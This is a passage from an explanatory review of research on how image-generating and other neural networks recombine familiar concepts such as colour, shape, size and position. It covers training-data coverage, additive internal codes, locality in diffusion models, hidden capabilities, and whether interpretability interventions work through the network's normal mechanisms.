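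### Which combinations the training data must contain

Students' success depended on which tasks they were trained on. When Redhardt and colleagues left a module out of the training tasks, students failed on tasks that required it. Students also did poorly when the modules formed two groups that never appeared together in a training task. In that case, two different hyperteachers can produce the same training data but give different outputs on tasks that mix the groups, so no learner is guaranteed to get those tasks right.

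Students still did well when a few modules appeared much more often than the rest, but they did noticeably worse when some modules were rare, typically appearing in a single training task. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can simply memorise a module it encounters so seldom. An image generator is in much the same position when a colour appears on only one shape in its training data.

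They also proved that a network of moderate size can, in principle, perform every task. A multilayer perceptron can match a hyperteacher with M modules to within an error ε using a number of neurons of the order of

1/√ε + M

The proof constructs such a network. Its first layer adds up the selected modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. Later layers multiply the result by x, using the identity

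ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4

A ReLU network can only approximate the squaring function, using straight segments. Halving the length of the segments cuts the error to a quarter, which accounts for the term 1/√ε. Storing every task separately would take far more neurons, since there are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32.

The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues think that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that as the number of modules grows, the general rule becomes much simpler than a list of memorised tasks. They do not determine when gradient descent is certain to find the general rule.

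### Two meanings of more data

Sethi and colleagues found that more images don't improve recombination, while Redhardt and colleagues conclude that more data does. The findings are compatible because Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks. They also generated new inputs throughout training, so no task was short of examples. In the image experiments, this would correspond to increasing the number of combinations while keeping density high.

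These results also help explain how training on a small share of the combinations can be enough. One per cent of 560 selections of modules is five or six, too few to pair each of the 16 modules with many others. One per cent of 906,192 is about 9,000, so every module appears with many different partners. If colours and shapes worked the same way and six colours per shape were always enough, 100 shapes in 100 colours would need only 600 training combinations out of 10,000. That is a guess, since the largest experiment on colour and shape had 128 combinations, and position and shape needed more pairings than colour and shape did.

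The hyperteacher is also a favourable case because it combines modules by the same rule in every task and the student always receives a complete description. Objects in photographs hide one another, and captions leave things out. As Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, the process behind real data is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a training set contains the right combinations.

### Values outside the training range

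Training a model on more combinations of familiar values does not teach it to produce values missing from its training data. In single-concept tests by Sethi and colleagues, models extrapolated poorly, though their wrong outputs partly approximated the right answer. Circles that should have been very large came out squarish, and circles that belonged near the edge of the picture came out closer to the centre.

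The tests went further outside the training range for some concepts than for others, so Sethi and colleagues compared values that lay outside it by no more than a sixth of its width. On these values, every run got size right, but accuracy on position was still only 29.7%. The limits on size also changed with the training data, so they were not simply due to some sizes being hard to draw. A model trained on circles with radii of 9 to 16 pixels could draw radii of 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 could draw 7 to at least 32.

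Training on more images made no difference beyond chance. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with about the same number of training steps, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.4% on sizes somewhat outside the training range and from 67.7% to 73.5% on such positions. On rotation it fell from 81.2% to 64.2%, but single runs differed by more than that. Training on more distinct values seemed to help. Models trained on every whole degree from 45° to 315° averaged 68.0% on unfamiliar angles, whereas a model trained on steps of 30° over a slightly narrower range, 45° to 285°, got 14.7%. The 30° result comes from a single run.

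Changes to the model's design helped some concepts and harmed others. The table gives average accuracy outside the training range.

| Design | Size | Position | Rotation | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 22 million parameters | 51.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| Label adjusts every layer | 31.0 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 72.5 |
| Compressed images instead of pixels | 7.1 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 48.8 |
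| Larger model, 306 million parameters | 44.5 | 42.5 | 62.0 | 72.1 |

The standard model is a transformer. A U-Net of the same size did best on the number of objects, with 79.6%, but scored only 11.2% on rotation, the same as always drawing the nearest angle in the training data. Part of the loss with compressed images came from the network dividing them too coarsely. Using 64 pieces per image instead of 16 raised accuracy on size from 7.1% to 36.1%.

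The form of the label also had a large effect. The standard model passes a number through a simple linear layer, so nearby sizes start out as nearby inputs. With two common alternatives that encode the number as waves of different frequencies, accuracy on size fell below 10%. Sethi and colleagues also replaced the number with a sentence passed through the text encoder CLIP. In that single run, the model still drew all the training sizes correctly, but its accuracy on sizes in between dropped from 96.8% to 13.3%, and its accuracy on sizes beyond the range dropped to zero. Commercial image generators also take their instructions as text, so they may be worse at unfamiliar values than the experiments with exact labels suggest.

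All these comparisons used one concept at a time. They don't show which design is best at recombining concepts.

### Image generators in use

Sethi and colleagues tested eight pre-trained text-to-image models with simple prompts for red circles or arrows on a white background. The strongest model, FLUX.2 klein, released by Black Forest Labs in 2026, put the object in the correct cell of a nine-cell grid 89.4% of the time, pointed an arrow in the correct one of eight directions 74.4% of the time, and drew the correct number of circles 58.0% of the time. PixArt-α scored 11.1% on position, no better than chance.

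The requested size had little effect on what any of the eight models drew. When the requested width of a circle increased by ten pixels, the circles they drew widened by less than one pixel on average. This may be because captions seldom state what share of a picture an object fills.

Each of these prompts tested one concept. If FLUX.2 klein's failures were independent, it would satisfy a prompt specifying number, position and direction only 39% of the time (0.58 × 0.894 × 0.744). This estimate is rough at best, because failures aren't always independent. In the small models, an unfamiliar position also spoiled the object's size and shape.

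Redhardt and colleagues tested prompts with several concepts on four models from before 2026, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wrote 27 types of prompt, such as one for three animals made of fire, ice and wood. An image counted as a success only if a vision-language model could identify every requested element in it. Success rates varied widely between types of prompt, but much the same types were difficult for all four models. Success was more common where a probe could read the requested elements from the model's internal state.

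Two results from 2026 indicate that text-to-image models still have trouble with several concepts at once. Jeong and colleagues studied prompts with several objects, and Lei and colleagues studied unusual combinations. Neither result shows how much a model recombines concepts and how much it repeats combinations it was trained on, because the companies' training data may contain some of the tested combinations.

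## What inside a model lets it recombine concepts

Many researchers believe that a model can recombine concepts if it has a factored representation, an internal code in which each concept has its own part or direction. The code for a combination is then the sum of the codes for its values. Suppose a network describes every picture with three numbers and has learned these codes:

red = (3, 0, 1), blue = (0, 3, 1), circle = (1, 1, 0), triangle = (0, 1, 4)

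Adding them gives (4, 1, 1) for a red circle, (1, 4, 1) for a blue circle and (3, 1, 5) for a red triangle. A blue triangle gets the code (0, 3, 1) + (0, 1, 4) = (0, 4, 5), even if the training data contains no blue triangles. Blue circle plus red triangle minus red circle also gives (0, 4, 5), so the codes for the three familiar classes are enough to work it out.

The same kind of sum goes wrong when done in pixels, where it leaves a discoloured ring around a small blue circle. An internal code avoids this because the model adds before it draws, and later layers can turn the code into a picture by a more complicated rule. But additive codes don't guarantee that those layers will handle an unfamiliar sum correctly.

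### Coverage and additive codes

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied when additive codes develop. They trained image classifiers to name two concepts in each picture, such as an object's colour and shape. These networks don't generate images, so the results cover only the codes. Each concept had n values, and each value appeared in k training combinations, so coverage was k/n.

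When each concept had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the classifiers were almost always right on familiar combinations. On combinations missing from training, accuracy at naming the digit in pictures of coloured digits fell by about 78%, although accuracy on some other concepts barely fell. Adding pictures of familiar combinations didn't solve the problem, but this was tested with only one combination per value. Every colour therefore went with a single shape, so no number of such pictures could have separated colour from shape.

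Wider coverage helped. To see why, Uselis and colleagues estimated one vector for each concept value and used an R² score to measure how well the sums of these vectors matched the network's codes. They also trained probes on pictures of all the combinations, including those left out of the network's training data.

| Coverage | Concepts readable by a probe | Codes additive | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
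|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Poorly (under 80%) | No | Chance |
| 25–75% | Yes (100%) | Partly | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Yes | Mostly (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

The middle row shows that a probe can read a concept from a code that isn't additive. Suppose a network gives red circles the code (0, 0), red triangles (0, 1), blue circles (1, 0) and blue triangles (0.4, 1). A slanted line separates the two blue classes from the two red ones, so a probe trained on all four can read the colour. But a classifier trained on only the first three will probably put its boundary halfway between red and blue, at 0.5 on the first number, and classify blue triangles as red. With an additive code, blue triangles would be at (1, 1), on the correct side.

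These coverage figures don't transfer directly to image generators. Some of Sethi and colleagues' diffusion models recombined colour and shape perfectly at 25% coverage. The classifiers' scores are also somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best checkpoint. Additivity and accuracy rose together as coverage increased, so we can't conclude from this experiment that additivity caused the improvement.

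### Two combinations per value

Additive codes would greatly reduce the number of combinations a learner needs to see. Uselis and colleagues prove that if each code is exactly the sum of the vectors for its values, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, then two combinations per value are enough to train a simple classifier that gets all the other combinations right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations, and with 100 of each, it is 200 of 10,000.

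Codes for familiar combinations can be chained together to give the code for a new one. Suppose the data includes red circles, blue circles and blue triangles. The code for a red triangle is then red circle minus blue circle plus blue triangle. Longer chains reach the other missing combinations, provided that the training combinations connect all the colours and shapes. If half the colours appear only with half the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, no chain links the two groups.

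The proof assumes that the additive code already exists, so it doesn't show that a network trained from scratch could learn from so few combinations. In the experiments, the code became strongly additive only at high coverage. The result is more relevant to a large pre-trained model, which might have acquired such a code from varied data and could then learn a new task from a few combinations.

Uselis and colleagues tested this on CLIP and on several networks trained only on images, including DINOv2. They estimated the vectors from two combinations per value, then used those vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model scored over 90% on at least one concept. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on properties such as shape, size and orientation. No model came close to the perfect score that the theorem predicts for additive codes, so the models' codes are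 only partly additive.

Their pretraining data may be part of the reason. Uselis and colleagues found that most of the adjective-noun pairs they checked never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. However, many of the missing pairs, such as "melted apple", describe things that people rarely photograph.

### When later layers mix the concepts again

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple drawing task to test whether separate codes are enough for recombination. A network receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y, and must draw a single round blob at that position in an N × N pixel image. One group of input units represents x and another represents y, so the input is factored by design.

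The training data left out every blob in a square region, either in the centre or in a corner. Every x and every y still appeared in training, so a blob in the missing region was only a new combination of familiar x and y values. The networks drew the familiar blobs well but mostly failed inside the region. They failed with four ways of encoding the positions, and had similar problems with and without convolutional layers.

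Their mistakes followed a pattern. Instead of one blob at the requested position, the networks drew several, some with the right x and others with the right y. Liang and colleagues found that the output was roughly a sum of two familiar responses:

output(x, y) ≈ output(x, average y) + output(average x, y)

Here "average" means the input code averaged over the training examples. The network uses the two inputs separately, but it overlays pictures it has stored for each. The blob should appear where the correct column and row cross, but the overlay keeps material from along the full length of both.

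To find out where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues measured how the activity in each layer changes with small changes in x and y. Let J_x and J_y be the lists of changes in all the layer's units. The factorisation score is

1 − |J_x · J_y| / (|J_x|² + |J_y|²)

The score is 1 if moving the blob sideways and moving it up or down change the layer's activity in unrelated directions, and 0.5 if both movements have the same effect. The score declined from layer to layer, and so did the accuracy of probes for x and y. The drop was especially sharp in shallow networks given just two numbers as input, probably because they had only a few layers to expand those numbers into a whole picture.

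A correct picture of a round blob would score close to 1, since moving the blob sideways changes different pixels from moving it up. So drawing the blob doesn't require this mixing. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the gap in the training data. The inputs form a complete grid of positions, but the training pictures leave out a region of it, and the layers distort the grid to fit. The distortion was clearest in that region.

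### Drawing each concept on its own

Liang and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways, both by making the network represent x and y separately in the space of the picture. The first gives each value of x and each value of y its own N × N grid of weights, the same size as the output, and penalises complicated grids during training. Without the penalties, the network fitted the training pictures best but did worst in the missing region. With them, the grids developed stripes, and the network could draw blobs in the missing region, even when that region was in a corner.

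The second repair changes only the data. Liang and colleagues added N pictures of a single vertical stripe, which shows x without y, and N of a single horizontal stripe, which shows y without x. A network trained on stripes alone drew a cross when given both positions. After training on a small number of ordinary blobs from outside the missing region, it learned to keep only the crossing point and drew proper blobs inside the region too.

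The second method also needed far less data. For networks trained only on blobs, the number of pictures needed to place 90% of blobs correctly grew roughly as N³. Networks that also trained on stripes reached the same accuracy with about 2N stripes and 7N blobs. Doubling the width of the picture therefore requires about eight times as many pictures when training on blobs alone, but only twice as many when stripes are included.

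For colour and shape, a similar training set might include plain patches of yellow and colourless outlines of strawberries. Liang and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they caution that their results come from a toy task. Leaving out a solid block of positions is also a harder test than leaving out scattered combinations, because positions in the middle of the block have no close neighbours in the training data. The blob experiment shows that separate inputs don't guarantee success, but they are sometimes enough. Diffusion models learn to draw small blue circles from separate labels for colour and size.

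### More objects than in training

A network can also keep concepts separate by letting each affect only its own part of the picture. Bradley studied this using CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The diffusion models trained on scenes with one to three objects and then had to draw more, at specified locations. Three models had the same design and the same training images but received the locations in different forms:

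- One received a 16 × 16 grid laid over the picture, with a mark in the cell of every object.
- Another received the same kind of grid, but with only one randomly chosen object marked.
- A third received a list of the coordinates of all the objects, in randomly chosen slots.

The first model could draw up to seven objects. The second failed beyond two, as expected given its incomplete training labels. But the third failed beyond three, although its list of coordinates contained nearly the same information as the complete grid. A grid has the same layout as the picture, so a convolutional network can easily match each mark to the region around it. With a list, the network must first learn which region each pair of coordinates refers to. Bradley doesn't test whether this explains the difference, but it would fit the finding that networks recombine x and y better if they represent them in the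 space of the picture.

### Local conditional scores

Bradley explains the first model's success with a property of its *score*. In a diffusion model, the score is the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable, and the network's noise prediction gives this direction directly. The score is a *local conditional score* if its value at each pixel i depends only on a set of relevant pixels Nᵢ and a set of relevant conditions Lᵢ:

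score at i = ∂/∂xᵢ log p(x_Nᵢ | c_Lᵢ)

In the CLEVR scenes, Nᵢ would be the pixels near i, and Lᵢ would be any requested location nearby. A request for an object in the top right would then not affect a pixel in the bottom left corner.

This matters because of how the probability of a scene breaks down. Suppose each condition cⱼ controls its own set of pixels Mⱼ, independently of the others, and B is the remaining background. Then

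p(x | c₁, …, c_K) = p(x_B) ∏ p(x_Mⱼ | cⱼ)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to a pixel in Mⱼ removes every term except the one for Mⱼ, which depends only on the pixels in Mⱼ and the condition cⱼ, so the score is local. Bradley also proves the converse, so for these sets of pixels and conditions, a model has local scores exactly when it treats the parts of a scene as independent. Such a model can draw seven objects because each region contains at most one object, as it did in training.

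Real scenes fit this only approximately, since objects cast shadows and hide one another. Bradley shows that the approximation improves as noise increases. It matters most at high noise, early in generation, when a diffusion model sets the number of objects and their positions. Later, at low noise, all three models mainly filled in detail from nearby pixels and made little use of the requested locations.

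Measurements supported this account. Bradley removed one requested location at a time and recorded how the score changed at different pixels. At high noise, the model with the complete grid responded only to nearby locations. The other two either responded to distant locations or did not respond to the request. Across seven models at three stages of training, those with more local responses could generally add more objects beyond the number in their training images.

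### Forcing a model to be local

A correlation can't establish that locality causes the success, so Bradley also built a version of the network that has to be local. It denoises the 128 × 128 pixel picture in overlapping patches of 40 × 40 pixels. For each patch, the network receives only the pixels and requested locations inside it, plus the patch's position, and keeps the central 8 × 8 pixels of the result. The table gives the largest number of objects each model could draw.

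| Form of the request | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grid, one object marked, local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of all objects | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| List of all objects, local network | – | 9 | – |

With the same data and labels, the local network raised the limit from two objects to nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches until each covered the whole picture, the failure returned, which is good evidence that locality caused the improvement. A local network trained only on single objects could draw five, though some of them merged.

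The table overstates the local networks' accuracy because the criterion was lenient. When asked for nine objects, the local network trained on scenes with one to three objects drew exactly nine in only 34% of images and ten in another 31%. The complete-grid model drew exactly seven in 79% of images when asked for seven. The local network with the list also often put objects in the wrong place, even when it had seen that number of objects in training.

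The intervention shows that locality is enough for this task. Locality works here because location is a property of a region. Local patches can't separate colour from size, because both affect the same pixels of a circle.

### Traces of locality in a text-to-image model

Bradley extends the theory to internal features to cover concepts that share pixels. A watercolour style affects every pixel in a picture of a cat, but style and animal might still depend on separate features inside the network. The theorem then holds for the features, but the task is harder because the network must learn to convert pictures into these features and back, and the right conversion changes with the amount of noise.

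Bradley looked for both kinds of locality in SDXL, a text-to-image model from 2023. One prompt asked for a dog on the left, a horse in the middle and a cat on the right. Each word had nearly the same influence everywhere in the picture, whereas "dog" should have mainly affected the left side if conditions were local in the picture. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the requested positions.

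The evidence for separate features was a little better inside the network. For 24 short prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories, Bradley recorded how each changed the network's internal state compared with no prompt. If two concepts depend on separate features, these changes should be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The average similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts from different categories and 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts from the same category.

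The categories are partly separate, but a similarity of 0.27 is still far from 0. Internal features also had only a small advantage over pixels. Similarity within categories was 1.4 to 1.6 times as high as similarity between them in the internal state, compared with 1.42 times in pixels. Even a similarity of 0 would not prove that the features are separate, because the theory requires other conditions too. Bradley calls these experiments merely suggestive.

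SDXL's training data is also secret, so nobody can say which of its combinations are new. Bradley therefore repeated the internal measurement on a model whose training images are known and got similar ratios, from 1.49 to 1.68. That model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that is definitely not in its training data.

### Continuous and discrete targets

The training objective may also determine whether a network keeps concepts separate. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* compares DiT, a diffusion transformer, with MaskGIT, which fills in hidden pieces of a picture by choosing tokens from a fixed list. DiT recombined shape, colour and size much better. The two models differ in several ways, so the researchers also tested two intermediate designs, MAR and GIVT.

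| Model | Training task | Output | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | Fill in hidden pieces | A token from a fixed list | Poor |
| GIVT | Fill in hidden pieces | Continuous values, from a mixture of bell curves | Much better |
| MAR | Fill in hidden pieces | Continuous values, by removing noise | Good |
| DiT | Remove noise from the whole picture | Continuous values | Good |

The largest improvement came between MaskGIT and GIVT, where the output changes from discrete tokens to continuous values. Predicting masked parts of an image can't be the cause of MaskGIT's failure, because MAR does this without failing. Diffusion isn't essential either, since GIVT doesn't use it. Changing how the images were compressed made little difference to DiT's final results. However, a model that predicts tokens also receives tokens as input, so the comparison can't separate the effect of predicting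 tokens from the effect of receiving them.

A possible reason is that only a continuous target has degrees of error, so correcting a slightly wrong red gives the network information about colour itself. The researchers propose a similar explanation but say they can only speculate about the mechanism. Continuous targets aren't sufficient, though, because the networks that failed to draw blobs in the missing region had also trained on continuous pixel values.

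Recombination also depended on the information in the labels. DiT recombined concepts reliably when its labels gave exact values, but some new combinations failed when the researchers replaced these with two broad categories, such as "red" for a range of hues. The same happened when they randomly removed each concept from 10% of the labels, and recombination was worst when they did both. Random gaps don't link any shape with a colour, unlike Park and colleagues' masking, which affected only red triangles. Incomplete labels can therefore impair recombination even when they don't favour a particular wrong answer.

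### Adding a continuous target

Since token models have practical advantages, such as faster generation, the researchers tried to improve MaskGIT instead of replacing it. They added a second objective based on JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). The network still predicts the hidden tokens, but it also uses its internal state for the visible tokens to predict the internal state for the hidden ones. The targets for this second prediction come from a slowly updated copy of the network, and the loss is the squared error, which is continuous.

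The modified MaskGIT recombined concepts better than the original, particularly in combinations at distance 2 from the training data, but still did worse than the continuous models. When the researchers switched off its attention heads one at a time, they found fewer heads that affected several concepts at once. The neurons with the greatest influence on each combination also overlapped less between combinations that differ in both concepts, such as red circles and blue squares. This fits the idea that separate internal parts help recombination, although the new objective could have caused the separation and the better recombination independently.

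The effect may extend beyond simple pictures. The researchers withheld some combinations of time of day and turning direction when training a driving-video model. A continuous version of the model produced these combinations 2.6 and 3.1 times as often as a token-based version, though both scored low.

They also trained Llama 3.2, a language model, on two card-game rules separately, then tested it on problems that required both. It solved 12.3% of them when it reasoned in continuous internal states and 4.9% when it reasoned in words. This is weak evidence about training objectives, because the experiment changed how the model reasons before it answers, and both scores are low.

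### Finding prototypes in a trained model

All these methods must be applied before or during training. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, instead try to use what a trained diffusion model has learned. They start with one picture of an unseen combination and generate more pictures of the same kind.

First, they add noise to the picture and change it step by step in the direction of the model's score, without giving any label:

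x ← x + η · score(x, t)

Here η is the step size and t is the noise level. The search starts from a noisy picture and ends at a local peak of probability, where the score is zero. This peak is close to a clean picture. Peaks at low noise tend to resemble individual examples, and those at higher noise represent broader groups. Wang and colleagues treat the peaks as *concept prototypes*.

They describe each prototype by an average value and a variance for every pixel, choose the prototypes that best explain different parts of the original picture, and multiply their probabilities. Prototypes with lower variance at a pixel have more influence on the result there. If one gives a pixel a brightness of 0.9 with variance 0.01 and another gives it 0.5 with variance 0.04, then with equal weights the result is (0.9/0.01 + 0.5/0.04)/(1/0.01 + 1/0.04) = 0.82. The combined distribution then guides the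 diffusion model as it generates new pictures. In an optional last step, the model learns a new label from these pictures by training a small set of additional parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested this on coloured digits against coloured backgrounds, training on 120 combinations and withholding 40. They also tested it on CelebA faces, training on 51 combinations and withholding 23. The F1 scores below measure how well the generated pictures match other real examples of the withheld combination in realism and variety.

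| Method | Coloured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Closest training class | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Original picture with random variation | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Combined prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Combined prototypes and extra training | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The method works well for digits. For faces, the prototypes alone did worse on this measure than random variation around the original image, although they produced more realistic images. With extra training, the prototypes did better than random variation, but the images got worse on FID, a measure of image quality.

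It's debatable how much of this is recombination. The method needs an example of the new combination, so it couldn't draw a yellow strawberry without a picture of one. The prototypes for the digits already had the right digit and both of the right colours, which makes them more like whole pictures than separate concepts. These results show that the model assigns high probability to some pictures outside its training classes, but not that it represents yellow separately from the objects that are yellow.

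### Correct pictures from disordered networks

Most experiments judge a model by its outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can be misleading, because a network can produce perfect outputs from a badly organised internal representation. The paper calls a representation *fractured* if it stores one concept in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled* if these pieces also affect things that should be independent. For example, a network might count apples and bricks with different mechanisms, each of which depends on the objects it counts.

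Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so one can also display the activity of every internal unit as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures over many generations by selecting the variants they liked. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to copy the skull.

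The two skulls look identical, but the networks work differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues also checked combinations of units and random changes to many weights at once, and found no hidden order.

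The comparison shows that correct outputs don't guarantee an orderly representation. It is weaker evidence on whether ordinary training prevents one. The copy was trained on one picture of a skull, so the mouth never varied and nothing in the data marked it as a separate concept. Symmetry is a fairer test because it was present in the data, but the network could fit the picture without using it. The bred network also differed in that its architecture grew gradually and people chose which variants survived. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. In the classifiers that Uselis and colleagues trained, it produced largely additive codes when coverage was high.

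Kumar and colleagues give an example from the language model GPT-3 (2020). It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but when asked to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. They acknowledge that larger models make fewer such errors, but argue that the fracture may remain inside them. This makes the hypothesis hard to test from answers alone, since it is compatible with both right and wrong ones.

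Tests on withheld combinations are stricter than the skull comparison, because a network can't pass them just by reproducing its training data. But a model that passes could still have a fractured representation that causes problems only in further training. An entangled representation might explain why Okawa and colleagues' model lost earlier abilities during fine-tuning, but so might the high learning rate.

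## Concepts a model can use before prompts reach them

A model that fails to draw an unseen combination on request may still be able to draw it. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, having an ability, from *performance*, using it in a particular situation. Park and colleagues give the example of a bilingual person who usually speaks only one of their languages. Listeners underestimate what this person knows unless a situation requires the other language. Similarly, language models did badly on several tasks in BigBench, a large collection of tests, but did much better when researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

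Park and colleagues define a model's capabilities as what it can produce by any method. They claim that a diffusion model learns a new combination of concepts in two phases. It first becomes able to change each concept separately, then learns to connect ordinary labels to that ability. Until it does, it has a *hidden capability*, which ordinary prompts can't bring out but changes to its internal state or to the strength of its input can.

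### Three ways to request a small blue circle

To test this, Park and colleagues used coloured circles with a fairly weak contrast between red and blue, so the models learned size before colour. They trained five models on data without small blue circles. At intervals during training, they requested these circles using the ordinary label and two alternatives.

One alternative, *overprompting*, exaggerates the colour in the label. When the usual label for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), for example, the researchers tried that label and four bluer ones, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the highest accuracy of the five.

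The other, *linear latent intervention*, keeps the label and changes the code that the model computes from it. A small network called the embedding module turns the label into a list of numbers, h, which the rest of the model uses. The researchers strengthened "blue" in this code and weakened "large":

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h_blue is the part of h in the direction of the code for a very strong blue, and h_large is the corresponding part for a large circle. If the two directions are perpendicular, α = 2 makes the blue part three times as strong and β = 1 removes the large part. The researchers tried four values of α, from 0.1 to 4, and four of β, from 0.1 to 1.

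With the ordinary label, some runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly from about step 8,000, and others never did. With either alternative, all five runs succeeded from about step 6,000. Around the same step, the images stopped moving towards a training class and began moving towards the requested one.

This doesn't yet prove that there are two phases, because a stronger input would also succeed earlier if the response to colour grew gradually. In the one-layer copying network, the output reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−at) of its target. If anything past halfway counts as blue, the ordinary input succeeds when at = 0.69. Doubling the input doubles the output, so the doubled input succeeds when at = 0.29, even though this network has no hidden capability.

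Results with classifier-free guidance count against this explanation. This standard method makes diffusion models follow their labels more closely. At each denoising step, it takes the difference between the network's predictions with and without the label and multiplies it by a chosen factor. If the response to colour grew gradually, a larger factor should smooth out the turn. Park and colleagues found that the turn stayed sharp and that guidance helped only after it. The two alternatives also began to work at about the same point in training, even though they change different things.

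The case would be stronger if Park and colleagues had reported accuracy for each strength of colour instead of only the best of the five. Their probe only distinguishes red from blue, so it would count a blue more vivid than the label specifies as correct.

### The part that learns last

Park and colleagues suggest that the second phase mainly changes how the model turns a label into a code. To test this, they put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints of the same run, leaving the rest of the network unchanged and using ordinary labels. If the early network then draws small blue circles, it was already able to draw them when given the right code, and lacked only the module that supplies this code.

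The transplant worked in only some of the five runs, from about the same step as the other two methods. The main text describes success only for runs in which ordinary labels work by the end of training, which is reasonable because a module that never learns to handle the label can't help an earlier network. The appendix is more cautious, and concludes only that the module and the rest of the network might have separate roles in some runs.

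### Capabilities that stay hidden

Overprompting also worked in the masked-label experiment, where half of the labels for red triangles left out the colour. With overprompting, the models drew blue triangles with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, whereas most runs still failed with the ordinary label after 2,000. The stronger blue input probably outweighed the link between "triangle" and red. If more training on the same labels doesn't remove that link, the ordinary label could keep failing indefinitely, even though the models can draw blue triangles.

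Park and colleagues found a similar case in the CelebA photographs, using gender and hats as the two concepts and leaving women with hats out of the training data. After two million training steps, the model still produced images close to women without hats when prompted for women with hats. When the researchers changed the model's internal representations instead, accuracy began to rise at around 500,000 steps. Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't combine the two concepts.

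They also infer a hidden capability in the models that learned three concepts, though some of these models failed on unseen combinations even after very long training. Their only evidence here is that the paths in concept space turned sharply when the models learned background colour. This is much weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because a linear network's path can also turn when it learns one concept faster than another.

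Park and colleagues show only a few examples in which overprompting helped a larger model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, combine concepts. They call this a proof of concept.

### When an intervention supplies the answer

An intervention can also produce the right output by adding something the model lacked. In the extreme case, a researcher could overwrite a model's entire internal state with a better model's, and the correct output would reveal nothing about the original model. It therefore matters how much the intervention adds and whether the model reaches the answer in its usual way.

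Grant, Han and colleagues found that common interventions often push a network into states that ordinary inputs never produce (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). Suppose the internal states for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

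Such a state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies h by weights W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change that layer's output. But an unusual state can also activate a pathway in the network that ordinary inputs never use. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the researcher will draw the wrong conclusion about how the network works.

To find out how easily this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. One kind of pathway consists of units that compute

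a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the layer's input, u is a direction, and b is slightly higher than any value that u·x reaches on the test prompts. If u·x never exceeds 5 and b is 5.1, the unit stays at 0 on all of these prompts. An intervention that pushes u·x to 7 raises the unit's output to 1.9, which can then affect the answer. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

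In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen used a search method that trains an intervention to change the model's answer. When the search ran on models whose planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. Measuring how close the altered state was to ordinary states didn't help identify these cases. On this task, the two simplest distance measures did worse than chance.

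Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later activity in the network. They reran the model but kept every later unit within the range it has on ordinary text with the same answer. If this removes most of the preference for that answer, the intervention depended on unusual activity. The test usually worked when individual units had left their normal range, but it was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

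At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways showed clear signs of such unusual activity. About 30% did in one verb-agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had prevented the search from using the direction most likely to matter. Misleading successes may therefore be rare in ordinary use but common when a researcher searches hard for any intervention that works.

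Park and colleagues searched very little. They took a direction from the model's own code and tried 16 combinations of strengths. None worked before the turn, whereas an intervention that supplied the whole ability should have worked then too. However, the strongest settings multiply part of the code by five, which may push it well outside its normal range. Park and colleagues also report no test like Liu and Chen's.

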